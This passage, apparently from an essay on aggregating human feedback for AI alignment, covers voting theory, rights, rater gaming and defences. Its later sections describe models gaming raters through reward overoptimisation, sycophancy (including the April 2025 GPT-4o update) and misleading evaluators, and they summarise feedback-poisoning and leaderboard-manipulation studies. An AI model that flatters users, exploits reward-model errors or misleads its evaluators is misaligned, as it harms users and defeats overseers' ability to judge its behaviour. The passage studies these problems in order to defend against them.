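Adding raters from other communities could make the majority more reliable. Suppose thousands of raters come from each of three equally large communities, and each community has a 70% chance, independently of the others, of an upbringing that helps its raters answer a given question correctly. The pooled majority is right whenever at least two of the three upbringings help, which happens about 78% of the time. If moral questions have correct answers, this is probably the best argument for recruiting raters around the world. It is weaker in practice because distant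 countries often share a religion, a colonial legal code or the same films, so their raters' mistakes aren't independent.

Some critics of jury theorems doubt that moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems don't strictly require moral realism. If a society's shared norms settle what is correct before anyone votes, raters can be more or less reliable about those norms. That makes the theorems useful for rules about manners, but the developer would then learn what the society's norms are, not whether they are good.

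### Fair procedures

A proceduralist drops premise 3 and argues that the AI should follow the outcome of a fair process, whether or not the outcome is correct. People often accept an election result they think is foolish, because they had an equal vote. By the same reasoning, a developer could withhold the funeral joke in Region 1 without claiming that the joke is wrong.

Gabriel defends an approach of this kind. He argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and that building the theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

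One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, rule out some actions and give little guidance about the rest. Rights to goods such as health care would guide an AI more but have less support. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI.

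Agreement on broader principles can be shallow. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these principles required. The largest share of the documents came from industry, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to remain under human control and to benefit the worst off. The veil protects minorities, since anyone behind it might turn out to belong to one. But people might choose different principles for a personal assistant than for an AI that runs public services, and nobody knows what forms advanced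 AI will take. The choice is also imaginary, so philosophers have to work out what people would choose, and they disagree about that too.

The remaining way is to combine people's actual views. An AI could continuously add up people's preferences, but these are often inconsistent, adding them up ignores how benefits are distributed, and Arrow's theorem limits every method of combining rankings. Gabriel also considers a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on the principles that govern the AI. Voting can give those principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't. But people would still have to settle who should vote, how to weight their votes, and how to choose the voting method without another vote.

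The proposal is closest to continuously adding up individual judgements, which has the weakest claim to procedural authority. A paid rater who labels a joke hasn't debated the rule, may not know what the developer will do with the label, and has no mandate from anyone else in Region 1. The US participants who voted on principles for Anthropic's public constitution had a better claim, since they could at least propose and reject them.

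### Rights as limits

On a rights-based view, people's feedback can decide many things, but some actions are ruled out however many people approve of them. Gabriel cites Ronald Dworkin, who called rights "trumps" over claims about the general good, and Robert Nozick, who called them "side-constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose that 95% of raters in a town want the AI to help publish the home address of a family they dislike. A rights-based developer would refuse, even if the figure rose to 99%.

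In the notation of reinforcement learning, the developer would look for

$$\max_{y \in A}\; p(y)$$

where *p(y)* is the predicted share of people who would accept reply *y*, and *A* contains only replies that violate nobody's rights. A penalty for violations isn't equivalent, because enough approval could outweigh it, just as local approval could outweigh the world's in a weighted average. Even with a strict limit, the developer would still need to detect violations. Gabriel warns that it may be difficult to guarantee respect for rights in an agent that learns mainly by optimising. A classifier that recognises violations will make errors, and if the developer trains it on the same raters' labels, the majority decides what counts as a right after all.

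The list of rights therefore has to come from somewhere else, and it needs a justification. Pointing out that most governments have accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is another appeal to widespread agreement. A better justification would explain why each right matters, for example that nobody can live a decent life under constant threat of violence. That is a moral argument, so this view still needs a moral premise. Its premise is more modest than premise 3, since a person can accept that violence against minorities is wrong without thinking that majorities are right about everything else.

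### A case in which countries disagree

Evans and colleagues, from the Pew Research Center, surveyed more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Among other things, they asked whether homosexuality was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives figures for 12 of the countries.

| Country | Say homosexuality is morally unacceptable |
|---|---|
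| Nigeria | 96% |
| Indonesia | 93% |
| Kenya | 80% |
| Turkey | 80% |
| India | 59% |
| South Korea | 56% |
| South Africa | 49% |
| United States | 39% |
| Brazil | 28% |
| Japan | 21% |
| Germany | 5% |
| Sweden | 5% |

A majority held this view in six of the 25 countries. The average share who held it is 35% if every country counts equally, but about half if countries are weighted by population, mainly because of India.

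Suppose a young man in Nigeria asks an AI to help him tell his brother that he is gay. The AI has the rule "Do not encourage immoral behaviour". If raters' verdicts on a warm, helpful reply match the survey, 96% of Nigerian raters and 5% of Swedish raters will say it breaks the rule.

A relativist who defines a community as a country's majority would call the reply wrong in Nigeria and fine in Sweden. But the choice of community can change the answer. In the United States, 59% of Protestants call homosexuality wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women do. The young man may also belong to a circle of gay friends, most of whom would presumably approve of the reply.

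A proceduralist would ask how people came to give these answers. Pew interviewed people in Nigeria face to face, and same-sex relations are a crime there, so anyone who disagreed with the majority had a reason to hide it. Such concealment could hardly explain most of the 96%. Still, a process isn't fair to the people it affects most if they can't safely take part, even when their answers wouldn't have changed the result.

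If the question of whether homosexuality is wrong has one correct answer for everyone, as realists think, about 95% of people are wrong in either Nigeria or Sweden. In that country *p*, the chance that a rater is right, is around 0.05, and recruiting more raters there would only make the error look more certain. Counting answers can't reveal which country it is, because people within each country share an upbringing. A realist has to examine people's reasons instead, for instance by checking whether their disapproval depends on a false belief about what gay people do, and whether it survives when that belief is corrected. Trends don't prove which view is right either. Evans and colleagues found that disapproval of homosexuality had fallen in several countries since 2013, but over roughly the same period the share of Indians who call divorce wrong rose from 53% to 65%.

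The rights-based view gives the clearest guidance, but only for part of the case. The AI must not reveal the young man's secret to his family or the police, or help anyone threaten him, whatever 96% of raters say. Whether he has a right to the AI's help is less clear. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, and a claim to assistance is the kind of positive right that has less support around the world. A developer who thinks refusing him would be unjust has to argue for that directly.

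Nigerian raters would still have a lot to contribute if the AI did help. They know far better than Swedish raters how a brother might react, what the police do, and which words would put the young man in danger. A developer could ask them these factual questions and use their answers to make the reply safer, without adopting their verdict that the AI shouldn't help him.

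## How raters can game the feedback

A developer who asks Nigerian raters how the young man's brother might react has to trust that they answer honestly and that they are in Nigeria. Every compliance label depends on similar trust. Feedback gaming means influencing the feedback score through something other than honest judgement or better behaviour. Raters do it for quite different reasons.

| Who | What they want | Likely trace |
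|---|---|---|
| Strategic rater with sincere values | An AI that follows values they really hold | Extreme scores, and rankings that put a favourite's closest rival last |
| Organised campaign | To win on one subject | Many similar verdicts on that subject in a short time |
| Holder of fake or duplicate accounts | Several votes, or several payments | Shared devices or payment details, short account histories, matching answers |
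| Paid rater saving effort | More money per hour | Very fast or uniform answers, pasted text, phrasing typical of an AI |

None of these traces is proof of coordination. If word of the fasting joke reaches a large congregation, hundreds of offended members may label it a breach within an hour without anyone organising them.

People who game the feedback for money usually don't care what the AI learns. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes survey participants who let an AI answer for them as trying to earn a few dollars, not to mislead anyone about the survey's subject. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) quotes the researcher Litman, who found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook. He concluded that what looks like a bot is often a person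 in another country who speaks little English. Such a person could judge every joke sincerely and still corrupt a comparison between countries, because the developer would record their judgements under the wrong country.

### Misreporting a ranking

The three-reply example shows how sincere raters can gain by lying. There, 60% of raters rank the fasting joke (A) first, then the tamer joke (B), then the refusal (C), and 40% rank them B, C, A, so B wins the Borda count by 1.4 to 1.2. A's supporters can't raise A's total, because they already put it first, but they can lower B's by falsely ranking it below the refusal. If a share *x* of all raters does this, the totals become

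$$A = 1.2, \qquad B = 1.4 - x, \qquad C = 0.4 + x$$

A wins once *x* is above 0.2, which is a third of A's supporters. If all 60% do it, A scores 1.2, C scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8. B's supporters can't lower A's score in the same way, because their honest rankings already put A last.

If raters on both sides of a disagreement lie about their rankings, both sides can end up worse off. Suppose replies A and B are jokes and C is a refusal. Half the raters prefer A, then B, then C, and the other half prefer B, then A, then C. If everyone ranks honestly, each joke totals 1.5 and the refusal totals 0. If each side instead moves the other side's favorite joke to last place, all three replies total 1.0, and the AI becomes equally likely to give each one, even though every rater prefers both jokes to the refusal.

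Raters need some idea of the aggregation rule to game it deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule, so publishing it is risky. But people can't hold a developer to account for a rule it keeps secret.

Real voters learn to exploit the Borda count. Kiribati uses it in some elections, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people there vote strategically and effectively, and nominate extra candidates to help a favourite. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses a variant that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Applied to the jokes, however, Nauru's rule makes A win by 0.73 to 0.70 even when everyone is honest, so a developer who adopted it to discourage lying would also change whose preference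 wins.

### Exaggerating a rating

When raters use a scale, they can also gain by exaggerating. CoVal's participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, and its scoring formula uses the mean. Suppose five people rate the criterion "jokes about fasting" at 4, 3, 2, −1 and −2. The mean is 1.2, so joking raises the AI's score. If the last person reports −10 instead of −2, the mean falls to −0.4 and joking lowers the score. If the first person then retaliates by reporting 10 instead of 4, the mean rises to 0.8, and the ratings now mostly reflect who is willing to exaggerate.

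The median, the middle rating, is 2 throughout. Raters who want the result as close as possible to their own opinion do best by reporting that opinion. The person at 4 would like a higher median, but they can only move it by reporting a rating below 2, which lowers it.

The median can fail to reflect how strongly a rater feels. If the person at −2 really felt −10, because such jokes had made their working life miserable, the median would still be 2. The median also gives little protection against duplicate accounts. Adding two fake ratings of −10 to the original five would move it from 2 to −1.

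Raters can't exaggerate a yes-or-no compliance label, but they can still give one insincerely. A rater who thinks the fasting joke is respectful, but would prefer an AI to avoid religion altogether, gains by calling the joke a breach. The developer would then mistake that preference about the AI's behaviour for evidence of what "disrespectful" means.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a related result for comparisons. In a limiting case where raters can misreport only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a rule that decides each issue by a separate vote and gives raters no reason to lie. Such rules generally require that a rater's preferences on one issue don't depend on the other issues. The three jokes don't meet that condition, because a false vote between B and C helps A.

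### Strategyproof training and its price

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to the whole training process. Let *J_i* be the average reward that a policy earns by rater *i*'s true values. Training is strategyproof if, for every rater,

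$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{*}, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here π̂ is the policy that training produces, *D_i\** is the rater's honest data, *D̃_i* is any dishonest alternative, and *D₋ᵢ* is the other raters' data. The condition must hold whatever the others report, so an honest rater never has to guess whether they are lying. A weaker version, called ε-strategyproofness, lets a rater gain at most ε by lying.

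Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for diverse raters, MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare, fail this test. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the score of the worst-off group. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of raters' average reward. A single dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare.

Suppose four of five raters want kind jokes and give kindness a weight of 1, while the fifth wants cruel ones and gives it −1. None of them cares whether jokes rhyme. The AI can tell a kind joke that doesn't rhyme (kindness 1, rhyme 0) or a cruel one that does (kindness −1, rhyme 1). The average weight on kindness is 0.6, so the kind joke scores 0.6 and the cruel one −0.6. But if the fifth rater answers as if they gave rhyme a weight of 10, the average weight on rhyme becomes 2, and the cruel joke wins, 1.4 to 0.6.

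In the published proof, one rater likewise overstates a preference about something that matters to nobody. In the worst case, raters' average welfare is almost zero, when the best policy would have made it high. Developers shouldn't expect a result this bad, because rhyme and cruelty won't coincide so neatly in most datasets.

A strategyproof training method must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two replies that are fixed regardless of what the raters want. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s. Under the theorem, a voting rule that can choose among three or more options is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how to turn an RLHF problem into an election, so that a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, to which the theorem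 applies.

Both can be terrible. The two fixed replies might be worthless to everybody. As for the dictator, suppose that one of *k* raters finds the fasting joke worth 1 and the tamer joke worth 0.99, while everyone else finds the fasting joke worth 0 and the tamer joke worth 1. The tamer joke would give an average welfare of almost 1. The dictator's favourite gives

$$\frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

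In the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, or about 0.33% with 300 raters.

Following a rater chosen at random is also strategyproof and seems much fairer. But it fails in the same way if each rater has a favourite that nobody else likes, and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The chosen rater's favourite again gives an average of 1/*k*.

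### The pessimistic median

Because exact strategyproofness costs so much, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed data most probable.) The method has five steps:

1. For each rater separately, estimate how much weight they give to each feature of a reply, such as kindness or rhyme.
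2. Work out the range of weights that the rater's limited data could plausibly support.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, using every combination of plausible weights. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by whichever of those medians is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

With enough data, the medians in the joke example are 1 for kindness and 0 for rhyme, even after the fifth rater's lie, so the kind joke wins. The pessimism in step 4 keeps the AI from relying on features for which the raters' data provide little information.

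Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes. κ_i is larger when rater *i*'s comparisons cover the range of possible policies poorly, and κ\* is a similar measure for the best policy. More comparisons per rater reduce both the temptation to lie and the loss.

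More raters reduce the first part of the loss but increase the second. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. These are upper limits, and the method may do better in practice. Still, a global project would normally have thousands of people judge a few dozen replies each, while the guarantee is better suited to fewer people judging many more replies each.

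The method also needs assumptions that ethical judgement may not satisfy:

- Each rater's values are a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. A rater who likes teasing among friends and hates it from a machine doesn't fit unless the developer thought of that distinction.
- The AI can adjust every feature independently. Many jokes are funny because they are unkind, so an AI can't always increase humour and hold kindness fixed.
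- Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and a dishonest one answers consistently, as if they had some other set of weights.
- The median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows. In the example of advice about Pell Grants, the mean benefit is 1.2 units but the median is −1, however many students take part.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also rejects full strategyproofness as too restrictive, and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under its method, a group's best strategy still includes naming its real first choice. That seems a reasonable target, because people are less likely to learn a complicated lie if it gains them little.

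### Raters who let an AI answer

The best-documented kind of gaming is having a language model do the task, which requires no strategy. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model when asked to summarise text. Asking them not to, and making it less convenient, cut the figure by about half. By 2025, an AI agent could complete a whole survey. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Euronews (2025) reported his warning that such agents could easily bias opinion poll results.

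Westwood's experiment doesn't show how often people use such agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched in person, then gave the five that best distinguished agents from people to respondents on seven online platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

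More sophisticated agents could have escaped notice. The tests caught every agent that outside experts had built without seeing the tests, but never caught one whose designer knew all of them. It cost more than $6 to complete a survey that paid $1, which would deter anyone doing it for the money, but a campaign to change an AI's behaviour might be willing to pay that much.

AI answers can also change the result on an ethical question. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the responses that failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person. The effect may be unusually large on this question, because people who let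 an AI answer a survey probably think it's acceptable.

Suppose 85% of people in Region 3 say the fasting joke broke the rule, and an AI answering in their place says so 20% of the time. The measured figure is 81% if the AI supplies 6% of the region's labels, and 58% if it supplies 41%. If the same few AI models answer for people in every region, the regions will also look more alike than they are. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn that AI answers vary less than people's and lean towards Western norms. The developer would then be training its AI partly on other AIs' opinions instead of the diverse human judgement it paid for.

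Some researchers think the alarm about chatbots answering surveys is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study, which used Prolific's own detection tool and only participants with high approval ratings. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

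Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a convincing account for months while a platform watches for odd patterns. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is sound. Across the studies, the choice of platform matters a great deal, and the low figures come from platforms that check participants carefully.

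### Manipulated rankings and training data

Public rankings of AI models give a rough idea of what dishonest voters could do. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors compare two anonymous replies, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in simulations that about a thousand dishonest votes could noticeably change a model's position. Moving the third-placed model to first took 1,668 votes, although it already had more than 77,000. The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no actual attempts at such manipulation, and worked with the researchers on stronger protections.

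Fleisig and colleagues tested several kinds of manipulation on a copy of about 100,000 votes. Moving a model up two or three places took dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total, and some models rose 20 places with up to 10%. Votes on comparisons that didn't include the favoured model also helped it, as the false votes between B and C did. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a larger pool of voters is safer, but not dramatically.

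Corrupted feedback can change a model's behaviour as well as its ranking. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Best-of-Venom* by adding false comparisons to two public datasets. The comparisons favoured replies that praised or criticised a chosen target, such as a drinks company or refugees. In one dataset, adding false comparisons equal to less than 5% of the original data made the reward model prefer such replies 88% of the time, up from 22%. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem. In most of the experiments, one round of further training doubled how often the AI itself produced such replies.

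Even a person with no special access may be able to game the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated one ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote replies up or down. A few hundred interactions were enough to make a small model assert false facts to other users. But a tenth of all the feedback in the main experiments was malicious, and that share might be far smaller in a popular product with many other users. Hillel and colleagues reply that in some research on corrupted training data, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. The experiments didn't attack a live product or use compliance labels, but they give developers good reason not to train directly on votes from anonymous visitors.

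### Defences and the people they exclude

Identity checks are the most direct defence against duplicate accounts, and they help explain why some survey platforms have so few AI respondents. But they exclude people who have no documents or bank account, and a family that shares one phone can look like a single person with several accounts. They also put some raters in danger. A gay man in Nigeria has good reason not to put his name to an honest verdict on the AI's reply to the young man. A local organisation could confirm that raters are real and distinct without giving the developer their names, if one exists that the raters trust.

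Attention checks catch people who click without reading, but a language model may pass them. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to detect inattention and that language models follow complex instructions well. Newer tests look at how a person types or pastes text, but they can flag an honest rater as an AI. Rilla and colleagues note that some participants use AI innocently, to translate instructions or improve their writing. On a global project, these are likely to be the raters who know the least English, who are also the hardest for the developer to recruit.

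The share of excluded people who are honest depends on how common cheating is. If 2.4% of honest people fail the tests and the tests catch every AI, Prolific's failure rate of 6% implies that AI gave about 3.7% of the responses. About two in five of the excluded people would then be honest. On Mechanical Turk, the same calculation gives about one in thirty. Honest people who use a translator or an old phone could also fail more often than the people the researchers tested in person.

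*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honesty when nobody can check the answer. The simplest scheme pays raters for agreeing with each other, which puts raters with minority views at a disadvantage. A rater in Region 3 who thinks the fasting joke is harmless would match a random rater from the same region 15% of the time, and could raise that to 85% by lying.

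Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does better. Raters give their own verdict and also predict how many others will give each verdict. Part of the payment depends on

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{actual share giving this verdict}}{\text{predicted share}}\right)$$

If raters predict that 5% will call the joke harmless and 15% do, that verdict earns log(0.15/0.05), or about 1.1. The majority verdict earns log(0.85/0.95), or about −0.1. A minority can therefore earn more than the majority when its opinion is more common than raters predicted. However, the scheme is hard to explain, and a small bonus won't sway anyone who wants to change the AI.

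Outlier detection is the most dangerous of these defences for honest dissenters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives each comparison *i* an adjustable correction δ_i:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A - \delta_i)}$$

Training penalises the total size of the corrections, so the model uses them only for the few labels that fit badly and learns its scores from the rest. That works if those labels are mistakes or sabotage. But if five raters in a hundred belong to a small religious community and object to a joke that the other 95 enjoy, the method can treat their objections as corruption. It would also tend to miss a large campaign, because the campaign's labels aren't rare. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, which is sensible for a ranking. The equivalent in ethics would be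 looking for raters who label every joke about religion a breach, which would also flag many devout people.

A developer can cap raters' influence without guessing anyone's motives, either by limiting how many labels count from one account or by taking medians so that extreme ratings have less effect. Fleisig and colleagues also propose giving clusters of similar prompts equal weight, so that nobody can gain by flooding one subject. A limit on labels disadvantages a community with only a dozen raters, who may each need to label hundreds of replies for the model to learn their standards. In such cases, the developer could exempt raters it has met.

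For this proposal, the developer would do best to invite raters and randomly assign the replies they judge. Members of a campaign then couldn't volunteer in large numbers or choose which disputes to vote on, and sincere dissenters would lose nothing. Open feedback from users could still point out problems for the invited raters to judge. Any filter should flag labels for review before deleting them, and the developer should compare how often it flags raters in each country and community. If it flags 2% of raters in Region 1 and 15% in Region 3, someone should call a few of the flagged raters in Region 3 and ask them, in their own language, to explain their verdicts.

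## How a trained model can game its raters

Even if every rater is honest, an AI can raise its score without behaving better. Training makes a reply more likely if the reply raises predicted approval, whatever the reason. Suppose a user writes, "My grandmother left the table when I joked about her fast. She was being oversensitive, wasn't she?" The AI could exploit an error in the rule-compliance model. If that model has learned that replies containing "with the greatest respect" seldom break rules, the AI could add the phrase to every reply. It could flatter the user by agreeing that she was oversensitive. It could persuade the raters by inventing a tradition in which grandchildren tease their elders during a fast.

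New human labels would soon expose the stock phrase, because people would find it odd. They might not expose the flattery or the invented tradition, which work on people as well as on the model.

### When the score rises and compliance falls

Overoptimisation is training that continues to raise the predicted score after the real quality of the replies has begun to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Other reward models learned from the gold model's verdicts, and the researchers then optimised replies against those imperfect copies. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the AI chose the best of several sampled replies, the curve had the form

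$$\text{true score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly the copy's errors erode that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at *d* = 2, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at *d* = 8. A developer who watched only the predicted score could see it rise throughout.

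In the 2022 experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped less than intended. It raised the AI's predicted score at a given distance from that model, but didn't measurably improve the true score. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly by limiting how far the AI drifts, as stopping training earlier would.

More data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under simplified assumptions the gain over the starting model is at most

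$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among replies, *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If *p* is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.3σ, and 100,000 comparisons support 3.9σ. Ten times the labelling buys about 20% more.

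In their experiments, a large reward model again supplied the labels, and the best gain followed the predicted pattern closely as the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They didn't test human labels, and they selected or reweighted sampled replies instead of training a policy, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

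If the pattern does hold for human labels, developers of a global project should worry about regions with few labels. Suppose Region 1 supplies 100,000 labels on jokes about religion and Region 3 supplies 1,000. An amount of training that is safe for Region 1 could be far past the peak for Region 3, and the average over both regions might hide the damage. The developers would need to look for the peak in each region separately.

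### Why training increases flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistaken view and 0 if it doesn't. Under the standard training objective, the share of agreeing replies changes by

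$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

where *r* is the reward, τ is the strength of the drift penalty, and both quantities are calculated over the starting model's replies. Agreement therefore becomes more common when agreeing replies tend to earn more reward.

Suppose the starting model sides with the grandson in 30% of its replies, and those replies score 0.5 higher than ones suggesting an apology. The trained AI then sides with him 41% of the time when τ = 1, 76% when τ = 0.25, and 98% when τ = 0.1. Strong optimisation (low τ) can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies score lower on average, as long as a few of them score extremely high.

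Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the AI more sycophantic on the first group of questions and less so on the second. Raters may reward flattery more often on ethical questions, because they can't look up whether, for example, a grandmother was oversensitive.

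Studies of moral advice suggest that trained models often side with the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The models are no longer current, and the votes probably reflect American norms, but 51% is still a high rate of disagreement, given that every verdict went against the writer.

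In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. If these people had been raters, training on their scores would have taught the AI to give the advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

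*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that the same model often gave a different verdict on a Reddit post when replying to its writer than when judging it independently. The replies tended to be more agreeable or to avoid taking a stance. At least some of the problem, then, is that models don't tell users the critical verdicts they are able to reach.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot somewhat less when they found it obsequious and more when they found it excited. Uncritical agreement had no clear relationship with trust. Training on human approval might therefore remove the obsequiousness but leave the uncritical agreement, which does more harm to a user who needs to hear that he was unkind.

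These studies used preferences, quality ratings or surveys. Compliance labels probably reward flattery less, since a rater can enjoy a reply and still say it breaks the rule. However, none of these studies tested this, and a vague rule such as "Give good advice" would bring the problem back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this failure in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

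The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April. Two days later the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so they can hardly detect an AI that has learned to please people too much. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

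OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. It is still useful evidence for the proposal, because OpenAI's Model Spec already had rules against sycophancy. Those rules didn't help when the reward favored sycophancy and no test measured compliance.

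### Models that misled their evaluators

An AI can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, the reward model was trained on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide whether the AI was right. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but did not make the answers more accurate. The evaluators approved 70% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 47% before training.

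*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, seriously challenges those figures. It reports that the original study's code cut the stories so short that the AI couldn't have answered 86% to 88% of the questions from the text it had. The reward model received none of the story text, so it couldn't reward correct answers and rewarded convincing ones instead. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the deceptive pattern disappeared. They reran only this one version of the experiment and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

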